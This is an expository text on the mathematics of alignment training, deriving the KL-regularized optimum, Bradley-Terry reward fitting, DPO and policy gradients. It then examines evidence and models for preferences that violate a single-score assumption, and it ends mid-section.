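# Alignment training objectives and the assumptions in their derivations that fail in practice

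## The derivations and what they assume

A language model trained only to predict text continues a prompt in whatever way its training data make likely, which can be rude, false or useless. Developers therefore train it further on signals about which responses are good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses signals from people who compare responses, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses signals from programs that check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code. This stage is called alignment training because it aims to bring the model's behaviour into line with what people want.

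Most of these methods start from a derivation that defines an ideal model, then shows by algebra that a procedure a computer can run has that model as its solution. The algebra is usually right, but it depends on premises, such as that people's choices between responses follow a particular probability distribution, or that the model being trained can represent the ideal solution exactly. A training run can violate a premise without producing an error message, so it helps to know where each one enters the derivation.

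### Policies, preference pairs and reward models

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete response to it. A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every response, and in reinforcement learning this distribution is called a policy. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so $\pi(y\mid x)$ is a product of token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ denotes the policy with those parameters. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model before preference training.

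RLHF starts from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better response. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is a vague remark about light and the atmosphere. An annotator picks the response that explains the mechanism, which becomes $y_w$ (the winner), and the vague one becomes $y_l$ (the loser).

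A preference pair records which of two responses was preferred, but not how good either one is. To score individual responses, developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs the number. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and indicated which they preferred, and the paper treated the fitted reward as the hidden factor behind their choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied this method to text, fitting a reward model to human choices among four continuations. It then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on that reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

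### The KL-regularized objective and its exact optimum

The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). The KL-regularized objective for a single prompt is then

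$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta>0$ sets how much reward a given amount of drift has to earn. Training averages $J$ over a set of prompts.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add a practical reason for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text close to its training data. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in where $r$ comes from, and the algorithms used in practice optimize approximations to $J$.

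Finding the maximum takes no calculus. Put both terms under one expectation, factor out $-\beta$, and write $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(x,y)}\right],\qquad g(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values do not sum to one. So divide it by its own sum, the normalizer:

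$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing inside the logarithm changes the expression by $\log Z(x)$, which has to come back outside:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which happens when $\pi=\pi^*$. This policy is the Gibbs policy, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole agent trajectories and traces it to older work that treats control as probabilistic inference. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

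For any policy, even one far from the optimum, the objective is below its maximum by exactly $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from the Gibbs policy.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of length 100. Much of the ingenuity in this field goes into avoiding that sum.

### Three responses, worked through

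With three possible responses the sum is easy. Take $\pi_{\text{ref}}=(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$, rewards $(1,\,2,\,0)$ and $\beta=1$.

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The fourth column sums to $Z\approx 3.776$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimum. B becomes the most likely response. A has a positive reward but still loses probability, because its $e^{r/\beta}$ is below $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference.

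In the last column, the log-ratio of B minus that of A is $0.671-(-0.329)=1$, which equals the difference between their rewards. DPO relies on this equality. Each individual log-ratio is lower than its reward by $\log Z\approx 1.329$, and adding that number back gives the rewards 1, 2 and 0.

Under $\pi^*$, the expected reward is 1.534 and the divergence from the reference is 0.205, so $J=1.329$, which equals $\log Z$ as expected. The unchanged reference policy scores 1.1. Always answering B earns the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of $\log(1/0.3)\approx 1.204$, so it scores 0.796, less than the reference policy. The optimum depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=10$ it is about $(0.494,\,0.327,\,0.179)$, barely different from the reference, and at $\beta=0.1$ B has a probability above 99.9 percent.

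### From comparisons to a likelihood

So far the rewards have come from nowhere. The usual way to get them from preference pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give each item a positive strength, and let the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ be $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A neural network more naturally outputs numbers of either sign, so set $p=e^{r}$. The fraction becomes

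$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. In the three-response example, people who follow this model prefer B to A with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.731$ and B to C with probability $\sigma(2)\approx 0.881$.

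To fit a reward model, one chooses its parameters so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a more complicated process. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) notes that if people choose as Bradley-Terry describes, the fitted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grows.

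Adding any number $f(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every difference between them unchanged, so no quantity of preference pairs can reveal $f(x)$. The Gibbs policy does not depend on $f(x)$ either, because the extra factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and $Z(x)$, and cancels. But the scale of the rewards does matter, since doubling all of them would raise the probability of choosing B over A from 0.731 to 0.881 and would also change the optimum.

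### Direct preference optimization

The classic pipeline first fits $r$ to the comparisons, then trains a policy by reinforcement learning to maximize $J$. The second stage takes a lot of compute because the model must keep generating responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which avoids both reinforcement learning and the separate reward model.

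Begin with the Gibbs policy for the true reward. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Write $\ell^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in this formula. Bradley-Terry uses only a difference of rewards, so subtract the expression for $y_2$ from the one for $y_1$:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\big(\beta\,\ell^*(y_1)+\beta\log Z(x)\big)-\big(\beta\,\ell^*(y_2)+\beta\log Z(x)\big).$$

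Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms are the same number, and they cancel. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, shows the cancellation in exponential form, where every term of the Bradley-Terry fraction carries a factor $Z(x)^\beta$. Either way the sum over $10^{500}$ responses is gone, and the preference probability depends only on the two responses in the pair:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell^*(y_1)-\beta\,\ell^*(y_2)\big).$$

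Up to here everything is true of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which nobody has. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and fits it by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)\right],\qquad \ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

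This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of $r$. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward. They also prove that rewards can be written this way without loss of generality. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives every response nonzero probability, then for each reward function there is exactly one shift, depending only on the prompt, that turns it into the implicit reward of some policy. In the example, the shifted rewards are −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329.

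The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\right].$$

Each step follows the direction that increases the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, with more weight on pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. When training starts from $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. When a pair's margin reaches 1, its weight falls to 0.269.

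DPO worked well enough that others adopted it. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each system's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO won about 61 percent of the comparisons, against 57 percent for PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The largest models in these experiments had about 6 billion parameters.

### Estimating a gradient from samples

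Reinforcement learning methods keep the objective $J$ and climb it. They need the gradient of an expected score $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$, which is again a sum over all responses. The way around it is the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of a sum into an average:

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)R(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

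The gradient of the expected score is an average over the policy's responses, so REINFORCE estimates it from samples. The algorithm generates responses with the current policy, scores each one, multiplies each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and takes the mean. PPO builds on REINFORCE.

Such estimates are noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, for instance the average score for the prompt, from every $R(y)$. This leaves the expected gradient alone, because

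$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The first equality holds only if the average is weighted by $\pi_\theta$ itself, so the samples must come from the policy whose gradient we are taking.

The three responses show how much a baseline can help. Suppose their probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of three adjustable numbers and start at $(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)$. Leaving out the KL penalty, we estimate the slope of the expected reward with respect to B's number from one sampled response. The estimate is −0.3 if the sample is A, 1.4 if it is B, and 0 if it is C. The probability-weighted average is 0.27. Subtracting the expected reward of 1.1 from each reward as a baseline changes the three estimates to 0.03, 0.63 and 0.33. Their average is still 0.27, but the variance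 drops from 0.56 to 0.07.

The same identity simplifies the gradient when the reward includes a KL penalty. PPO-style methods for language models subtract this penalty from the reward, so that $R(y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Because $R$ now depends on $\theta$, the gradient has an extra term, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$. This term is zero by the identity, so one can treat $R$ as constant in $\theta$ when differentiating.

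### The assumptions

Eight premises went into these derivations, and no method uses all of them in the same way.

1. Each response has a single scalar score, and people choose between two responses with a probability that is the logistic function of the score difference. Reward models fitted to comparisons rely on this. So does DPO, which drops the separate reward model and keeps the preference model. RLVR does not, since a program supplies the score. In the classification by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, some of DPO's relatives also replace the premise: IPO fits a squared margin, and KTO learns from separate good and bad labels.

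2. There are enough comparisons, everywhere they matter. Maximum likelihood recovers the true preferences only in the limit of large data. A reward model has to be right about the responses that reinforcement learning will later sample, and DPO needs comparisons that pin down every response to which the policy could shift probability.

3. The policy class contains the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive the Gibbs policy for a "general non-parametric policy class", meaning any distribution whatever. DPO needs $\pi_\theta$ to be able to equal $\pi^*$ if its solution is to match that of the two-stage pipeline. Reinforcement learning on $J$ needs this only to reach the Gibbs policy itself, because $J$ still ranks the policies that the network can represent.

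4. Training actually reaches the optimum. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Only at the optimum for the human reward does the implicit reward equal the human one, up to a shift per prompt. Any method that reads rewards off a trained policy's log-ratios depends on this. PPO gets its scores from elsewhere.

5. The normalizer cancels, or someone knows its value. In DPO it cancels because both responses share a prompt. A method that matches the log-ratio of a single response to a reward needs $\beta\log Z(x)$ itself. Policy-gradient methods never meet it, since it is a constant in $J$.

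6. Transitions are deterministic: the chosen token, added to the text so far, fully determines what the model sees next. A whole response is then a string of the policy's own choices, and the Gibbs formula can treat it as one choice. DPO on multi-step interactions relies on this, and so do token-level readings of DPO that borrow from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The plain policy gradient does not. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that the probabilities of outside events drop out of it because they do not depend on $\theta$.

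7. The penalty has the gradient that $J$ calls for. This matters for methods that estimate the penalty from samples, among them PPO, which subtracts it from the reward, and GRPO, which usually adds it to the loss as a separate term. DPO has no sampled penalty, and Lambert reports that many RLVR recipes have switched theirs off.

8. The samples come from the policy in training. The policy gradient and its harmless baseline both need this. PPO takes several steps on each batch, so its later steps use samples from a slightly older policy, and it multiplies each term by an importance ratio to compensate. DPO's loss contains no average over $\pi_\theta$ and accepts pairs from any source, although Rafailov and colleagues prefer pairs that the reference policy generated.

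## One score per response: when preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a single score and that a logistic function converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. It also assumes that labellers' judgments are independent of one another, so the likelihood of a dataset is a product over its labels, and that all labellers share the same scores, so it doesn't matter who labelled which pair. Any of these four assumptions can fail while the others hold, and most repairs fix only one.

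The logistic function can be derived from a model in which a judge adds random noise to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly Bradley-Terry. Normally distributed noise gives a slightly different S-curve, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Statisticians call the function from score gap to probability the link function, and nothing known about human judgment is a reason to prefer the logistic one.

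### A cycle and a hidden split

Suppose three annotators rank three responses. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is perfectly consistent. Yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair, all three of these preferences have probability 2/3, so their log-odds are $\log 2$. Bradley-Terry then requires

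$$r_A-r_B=\log 2,\qquad r_B-r_C=\log 2,\qquad r_C-r_A=\log 2.$$

Adding the three equations gives zero on the left, because the terms cancel, and about 2.08 on the right, so no scores can satisfy all three. Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century.

Bradley-Terry scores can also fit the pooled data exactly without describing any annotator's preferences. Suppose half the annotators give A, B and C the scores 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. The first group prefers A to C 98 percent of the time, and the second prefers C to A just as often. In the pooled data every pair splits 50–50, which Bradley-Terry fits exactly with three equal scores. Annotators who were all indifferent would produce the same fit. If the first group makes up 60 percent instead, the pooled probabilities are 0.576 for A over B and for B over C. Bradley-Terry would then imply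 0.649 for A over C, but the actual figure is 0.596. So a mixture of two Bradley-Terry populations does not, in general, follow Bradley-Terry.

More pairwise comparisons would not reveal the even split. Raheja and Pochhi report more generally that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden annotator types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. In the example, rankings would quickly distinguish a split population from an indifferent one. The split population would mostly rank the responses A, B, C or C, B, A, whereas indifferent annotators would produce all six orders equally often.

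### Testing for violations

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$. Weak stochastic transitivity holds if $p_{ij}\ge\tfrac12$ and $p_{jk}\ge\tfrac12$ always imply $p_{ik}\ge\tfrac12$, which rules out cycles. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires $p_{ik}$ to be at least as large as both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$. Any model that gives each response a single score and applies an increasing link function to score differences satisfies the strong version, because the gap from $i$ to $k$ is at least as wide as the gap from $i$ to $j$ or from $j$ to $k$. A violation therefore rules out every such link function.

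Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so a dataset that is too small will usually pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead makes a violation of transitivity the null. For each triple, the test statistic measures how improbable the data would be under the nearest set of probabilities that breaks transitivity. The test confirms transitivity at the 5 percent level if the smallest statistic over all triples exceeds 4.23. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C in 70 of 100 comparisons each, the statistic is 16.5, which confirms transitivity. With 14 wins out of 20, the proportions are the same, but the statistic is 3.3, which is too low to confirm transitivity. The test needs equally many comparisons of every pair, which few RLHF datasets have.

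Transitivity is still weaker than Bradley-Terry. For a measure of the full condition, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, take the sum around the triangle from the example above. For a given prompt, let $\lambda(y,y')$ be the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. Draw three responses $U$, $V$ and $W$ independently from the distribution that supplies the responses in the comparisons and, averaging over prompts as well, define the triangle-curl as

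$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\lambda(U,V)+\lambda(V,W)+\lambda(W,U)\big)^2\right].$$

The sum of the log-odds $\lambda$ around every triangle is zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry representation exists. If one exists, the scores cancel, as we have already seen. Conversely, if every such sum is zero, we can fix any response $y_0$ and define the score of $y$ as $\lambda(y,y_0)$. Then $\lambda(y,y')$ equals the score of $y$ minus the score of $y'$. The theorem assumes finite log-odds, so it excludes pairs on which everyone agrees. Those pairs cause a separate problem for DPO, which IPO's squared loss addresses.

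The table keeps A over B and B over C at 2/3 and varies the third pair.

| Probability of preferring A to C | Sum around the triangle | What can represent the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2.08 | No ranking |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | A ranking, but no single score with an increasing link |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | A single score with a link other than the logistic |
| 0.8 | 0 | Bradley-Terry |

In the cycle (first row), if the three responses are equally likely, all three draws differ with probability 2/9. Draws with a repeat contribute zero, so the triangle-curl is $\tfrac29\times 2.08^2\approx 0.961$.

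Wills and colleagues connect this number to the loss that training minimizes. Take the best scores that a given network can express and the best predictor of any kind, including predictors that do not use scores. The excess loss $E$ is the gap between their expected logistic losses. Let $D$ be the smallest mean squared distance between the network's score differences and the score differences that best approximate the true log-odds by least squares. Then

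$$E\;\le\;\frac{D}{8}+\frac{\mathcal{I}}{24}.$$

A larger network can reduce $D$ but does not affect $\mathcal{I}$. If all true and predicted probabilities lie strictly between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is at least $\delta^2\mathcal{I}/6$.

By symmetry, the best scores for the cycle are all equal. Their excess loss is 0.038, between the lower bound of about 0.018 and the upper bound of 0.040. Equal scores give each response in a pair a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Ranking A above B above C would agree with people more often, 56 percent of the time on average, but any scores that produce this ranking have a higher loss. Nobody can yet estimate the triangle-curl from a preference dataset, since Wills and colleagues leave constructing an estimator to future work.

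### How often judges contradict themselves

Data on preference cycles are easiest to collect from language models acting as judges, which many developers use in place of human annotators. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare three other models' responses to the same instruction, showing them each pair in both orders, and counted how often the verdicts formed a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0 percent of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5 percent when they were close. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21 to 23 percent. For long-form answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

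A judge who flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples, yet would still follow Bradley-Terry, with all scores equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate therefore looks more like an inability to tell the responses apart than a systematic cyclic preference. Distinguishing the two requires repeating each comparison many times.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which pedestrian a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The prompts varied in wording and in the order of the items. They measured how far the win rates fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall in 1,000 datasets simulated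 from a single ranking and an arbitrary increasing link function. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, even with the wording and order held fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The excess shortfall in probability ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city sizes to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrians, so the violations are often real but small. The simulation approximates gaps between scores with gaps between average win rates. This approximation is less accurate when the scores are far apart, so the p-values slightly overstate the evidence against every possible single-score model.

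Human data are harder to test, because preference datasets usually contain few repeated comparisons of the same pair. Chawla and colleagues fitted several sets of scores to people's choices in the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The largest set, with 59 percent of the weight, favours sparing children and pregnant women. A second, with 26 percent, favours sparing law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15 percent resembles neither. One average score per pedestrian would hide the second set of preferences. But these shares come from a fitted model rather than from tracking individual respondents, and the data concern car crashes, not chatbot responses.

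Theory suggests that cycles should be common in small panels. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when at least three labelers rank $n$ responses at random, their majority votes contain a cycle with probability at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$, for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The same bound holds when the labelers draw their rankings from a Luce model, in which good responses tend to rank higher. Pairwise choices in such a population follow Bradley-Terry exactly. A cycle in the majority votes of five annotators is therefore weak evidence against Bradley-Terry for the population they come from.

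### What maximum likelihood recovers

Fitting Bradley-Terry to data that violate it still produces scores, and training gives no warning. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what these scores mean. Let $w(y,y')$ be the share of comparisons that involve the pair $\{y,y'\}$. For a single prompt, the loss equals

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\text{const}+\sum_{\{y,y'\}}w(y,y')\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big),$$

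where the divergence is between two coin flips with the given probabilities. The fit is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences, and the frequency of each comparison determines how much its error counts.

When Bradley-Terry holds and the scores can represent it, the weights do not affect the answer in the limit of large data, because every divergence can be zero at once. When Bradley-Terry fails, the weights can decide the ranking. In the earlier cycle, the scores are equal if annotators compare the three pairs equally often. If only 10 percent of the comparisons are between A and C, with the rest divided evenly, the fit puts A above B above C and predicts that people prefer A to C 68 percent of the time, when the true figure is 33 percent. If A and B are the rare pair instead, B ranks first, even though people's preferences have not changed.

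Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data by altering Bradley-Terry preferences while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry fit unchanged. As the sample grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the scores, measured against that fit, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did on unaltered data. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 0.102 to 0.066, because the model was approaching a fit that did not match the altered preferences. On the unaltered data, this error was 0.028 at the largest sample size.

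They also show that Bradley-Terry can hold for reasons that have little to do with human judgment. Suppose a developer builds pairs by sampling the winner from a strong model and the loser, independently, from a weak one. The resulting labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with the score

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of winners and losers. This score measures how much likelier the strong model is to write the response. A good fit to such data says nothing about whether human tastes have a single scale. Pairs in which someone wrote the winner by editing the loser violate the independence condition, and Pukdee and colleagues treat them as a warning sign that Bradley-Terry may not fit.

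### Comparing vectors instead of scores

One repair gives each response a vector instead of a number. In a general preference model, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on, the log-odds of a preference come from a skew-symmetric operation, meaning one whose result changes sign when the two responses trade places. In two dimensions it can be written as

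$$s(y,y')=v(y)^\top\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}v(y'),\qquad p(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(s(y,y')\big).$$

If every vector has the form $(r,1)$, then $s(y,y')=r-r'$ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If the vectors for A, B and C instead have length 0.895 and point 120 degrees apart, each beats the next with probability 2/3, which produces the cycle. Higher dimensions allow several such patterns at once.

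The evidence that preferences over text require this flexibility is weaker than the mathematical argument for it. To test the model, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* took responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, which rates qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, and built cycles by switching the criterion from one pair to the next. The resulting test sets had 216 to 363 examples. Because the cycles were constructed this way, the tests can show whether a model is able to learn them, but not how often annotators produce them.

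The statistical theory is fuller for a fixed set of competitors. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, put the log-odds of all pairs into a skew-symmetric matrix and limit its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which keeps the matrix close to low rank. Fitting the model is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. A looser limit makes the model more flexible but requires more data for the same accuracy, because their bound on the squared error of the probabilities grows in proportion to the norm allowed. Up to a constant, no other estimator can improve on that bound. Under their best predictive model for professional matches of StarCraft II, a strategy game, more than 70 percent of player triples violate stochastic transitivity. Such violations are more likely in a game built on strategies that counter one another than in a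 set of chatbot responses.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Without a scalar reward there is nothing to put into the objective $J$, so policy training needs a new goal. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies. Each generates a response to the same prompt, and the payoff to the first is the probability that people prefer its response:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\left[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\right].$$

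Raheja and Pochhi's definition amounts to finding a policy $\pi^*$ with $P(\pi^*\succ\pi)\ge\tfrac12$ for every rival $\pi$. This is a Nash equilibrium, because if both sides play $\pi^*$, neither can gain by deviating. A mixed-strategy equilibrium exists for any finite set of responses, even if the preferences contain cycles.

In the three-response cycle, the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3, and every rival then wins exactly half the time. If people instead preferred A to B 90 percent of the time, with the other two preferences still at 2/3, the equilibrium would be about 23 percent A, 23 percent B and 55 percent C, so the probabilities do not measure popularity. C gets the largest share because A's bigger win over B makes A a more tempting choice for a rival, and C beats A.

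Nash learning helps much less when the population is divided. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the unregularized equilibrium policy always produces that response. In the 60–40 split above, it always answers A, the response that 40 percent of annotators like least. A KL penalty makes this less extreme, as it does in ordinary RLHF, but the payoff still depends only on pooled votes.

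The game also takes more compute to train. In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function is fixed, but here the value of a response depends on the opponent, which changes during training. Simple gradient updates can circle the equilibrium without settling. Raheja and Pochhi cite EGPO, an extragradient method whose latest policy converges. Extragradient methods take a trial step, compute the gradient there, and apply it from the starting point, so a basic version computes two gradients per update. Judging also takes more work, since scoring eight responses with a reward model takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. A general preference model avoids most of this extra work by computing eight vectors and comparing them with simple arithmetic.

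### Several scores, or a distribution of scores

A mixture model goes after the assumption of a shared population directly. Chawla and colleagues give each component $k$ its own scores $\theta_k$, a weight $w_k$, and a probability $\alpha_k$ of choosing at random:

$$p(i\succ j)=\sum_k w_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

They hid all comparisons of a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden results, repeating this until each pair had been hidden once. The mixture matched or beat single-score models in most cases. The gains were largest on half-lives and pedestrians, and there was little or no gain on cities and jokes.

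The gains on half-lives are a reason for caution, because a half-life is a fact that does not depend on anyone's values. Chawla and colleagues attribute these components to persistent confusion about particular items. On the city task, for example, two components of DeepSeek-R1 14B rank Denver third by population, while the dominant one ranks it 41st of 50. A second component therefore need not reflect a second point of view. The method also becomes unreliable when the true number of components reaches five, and correlated noise can look the same as a mixture. Developers who want to know about groups of people would do better to record which annotator gave each label.

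*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps one model but replaces each score with a probability distribution over a finite set of ratings. The probability of a preference is the chance that a rating drawn for the first response exceeds one drawn for the second:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid x,y_1)\sum_{s'<s}p(s'\mid x,y_2).$$

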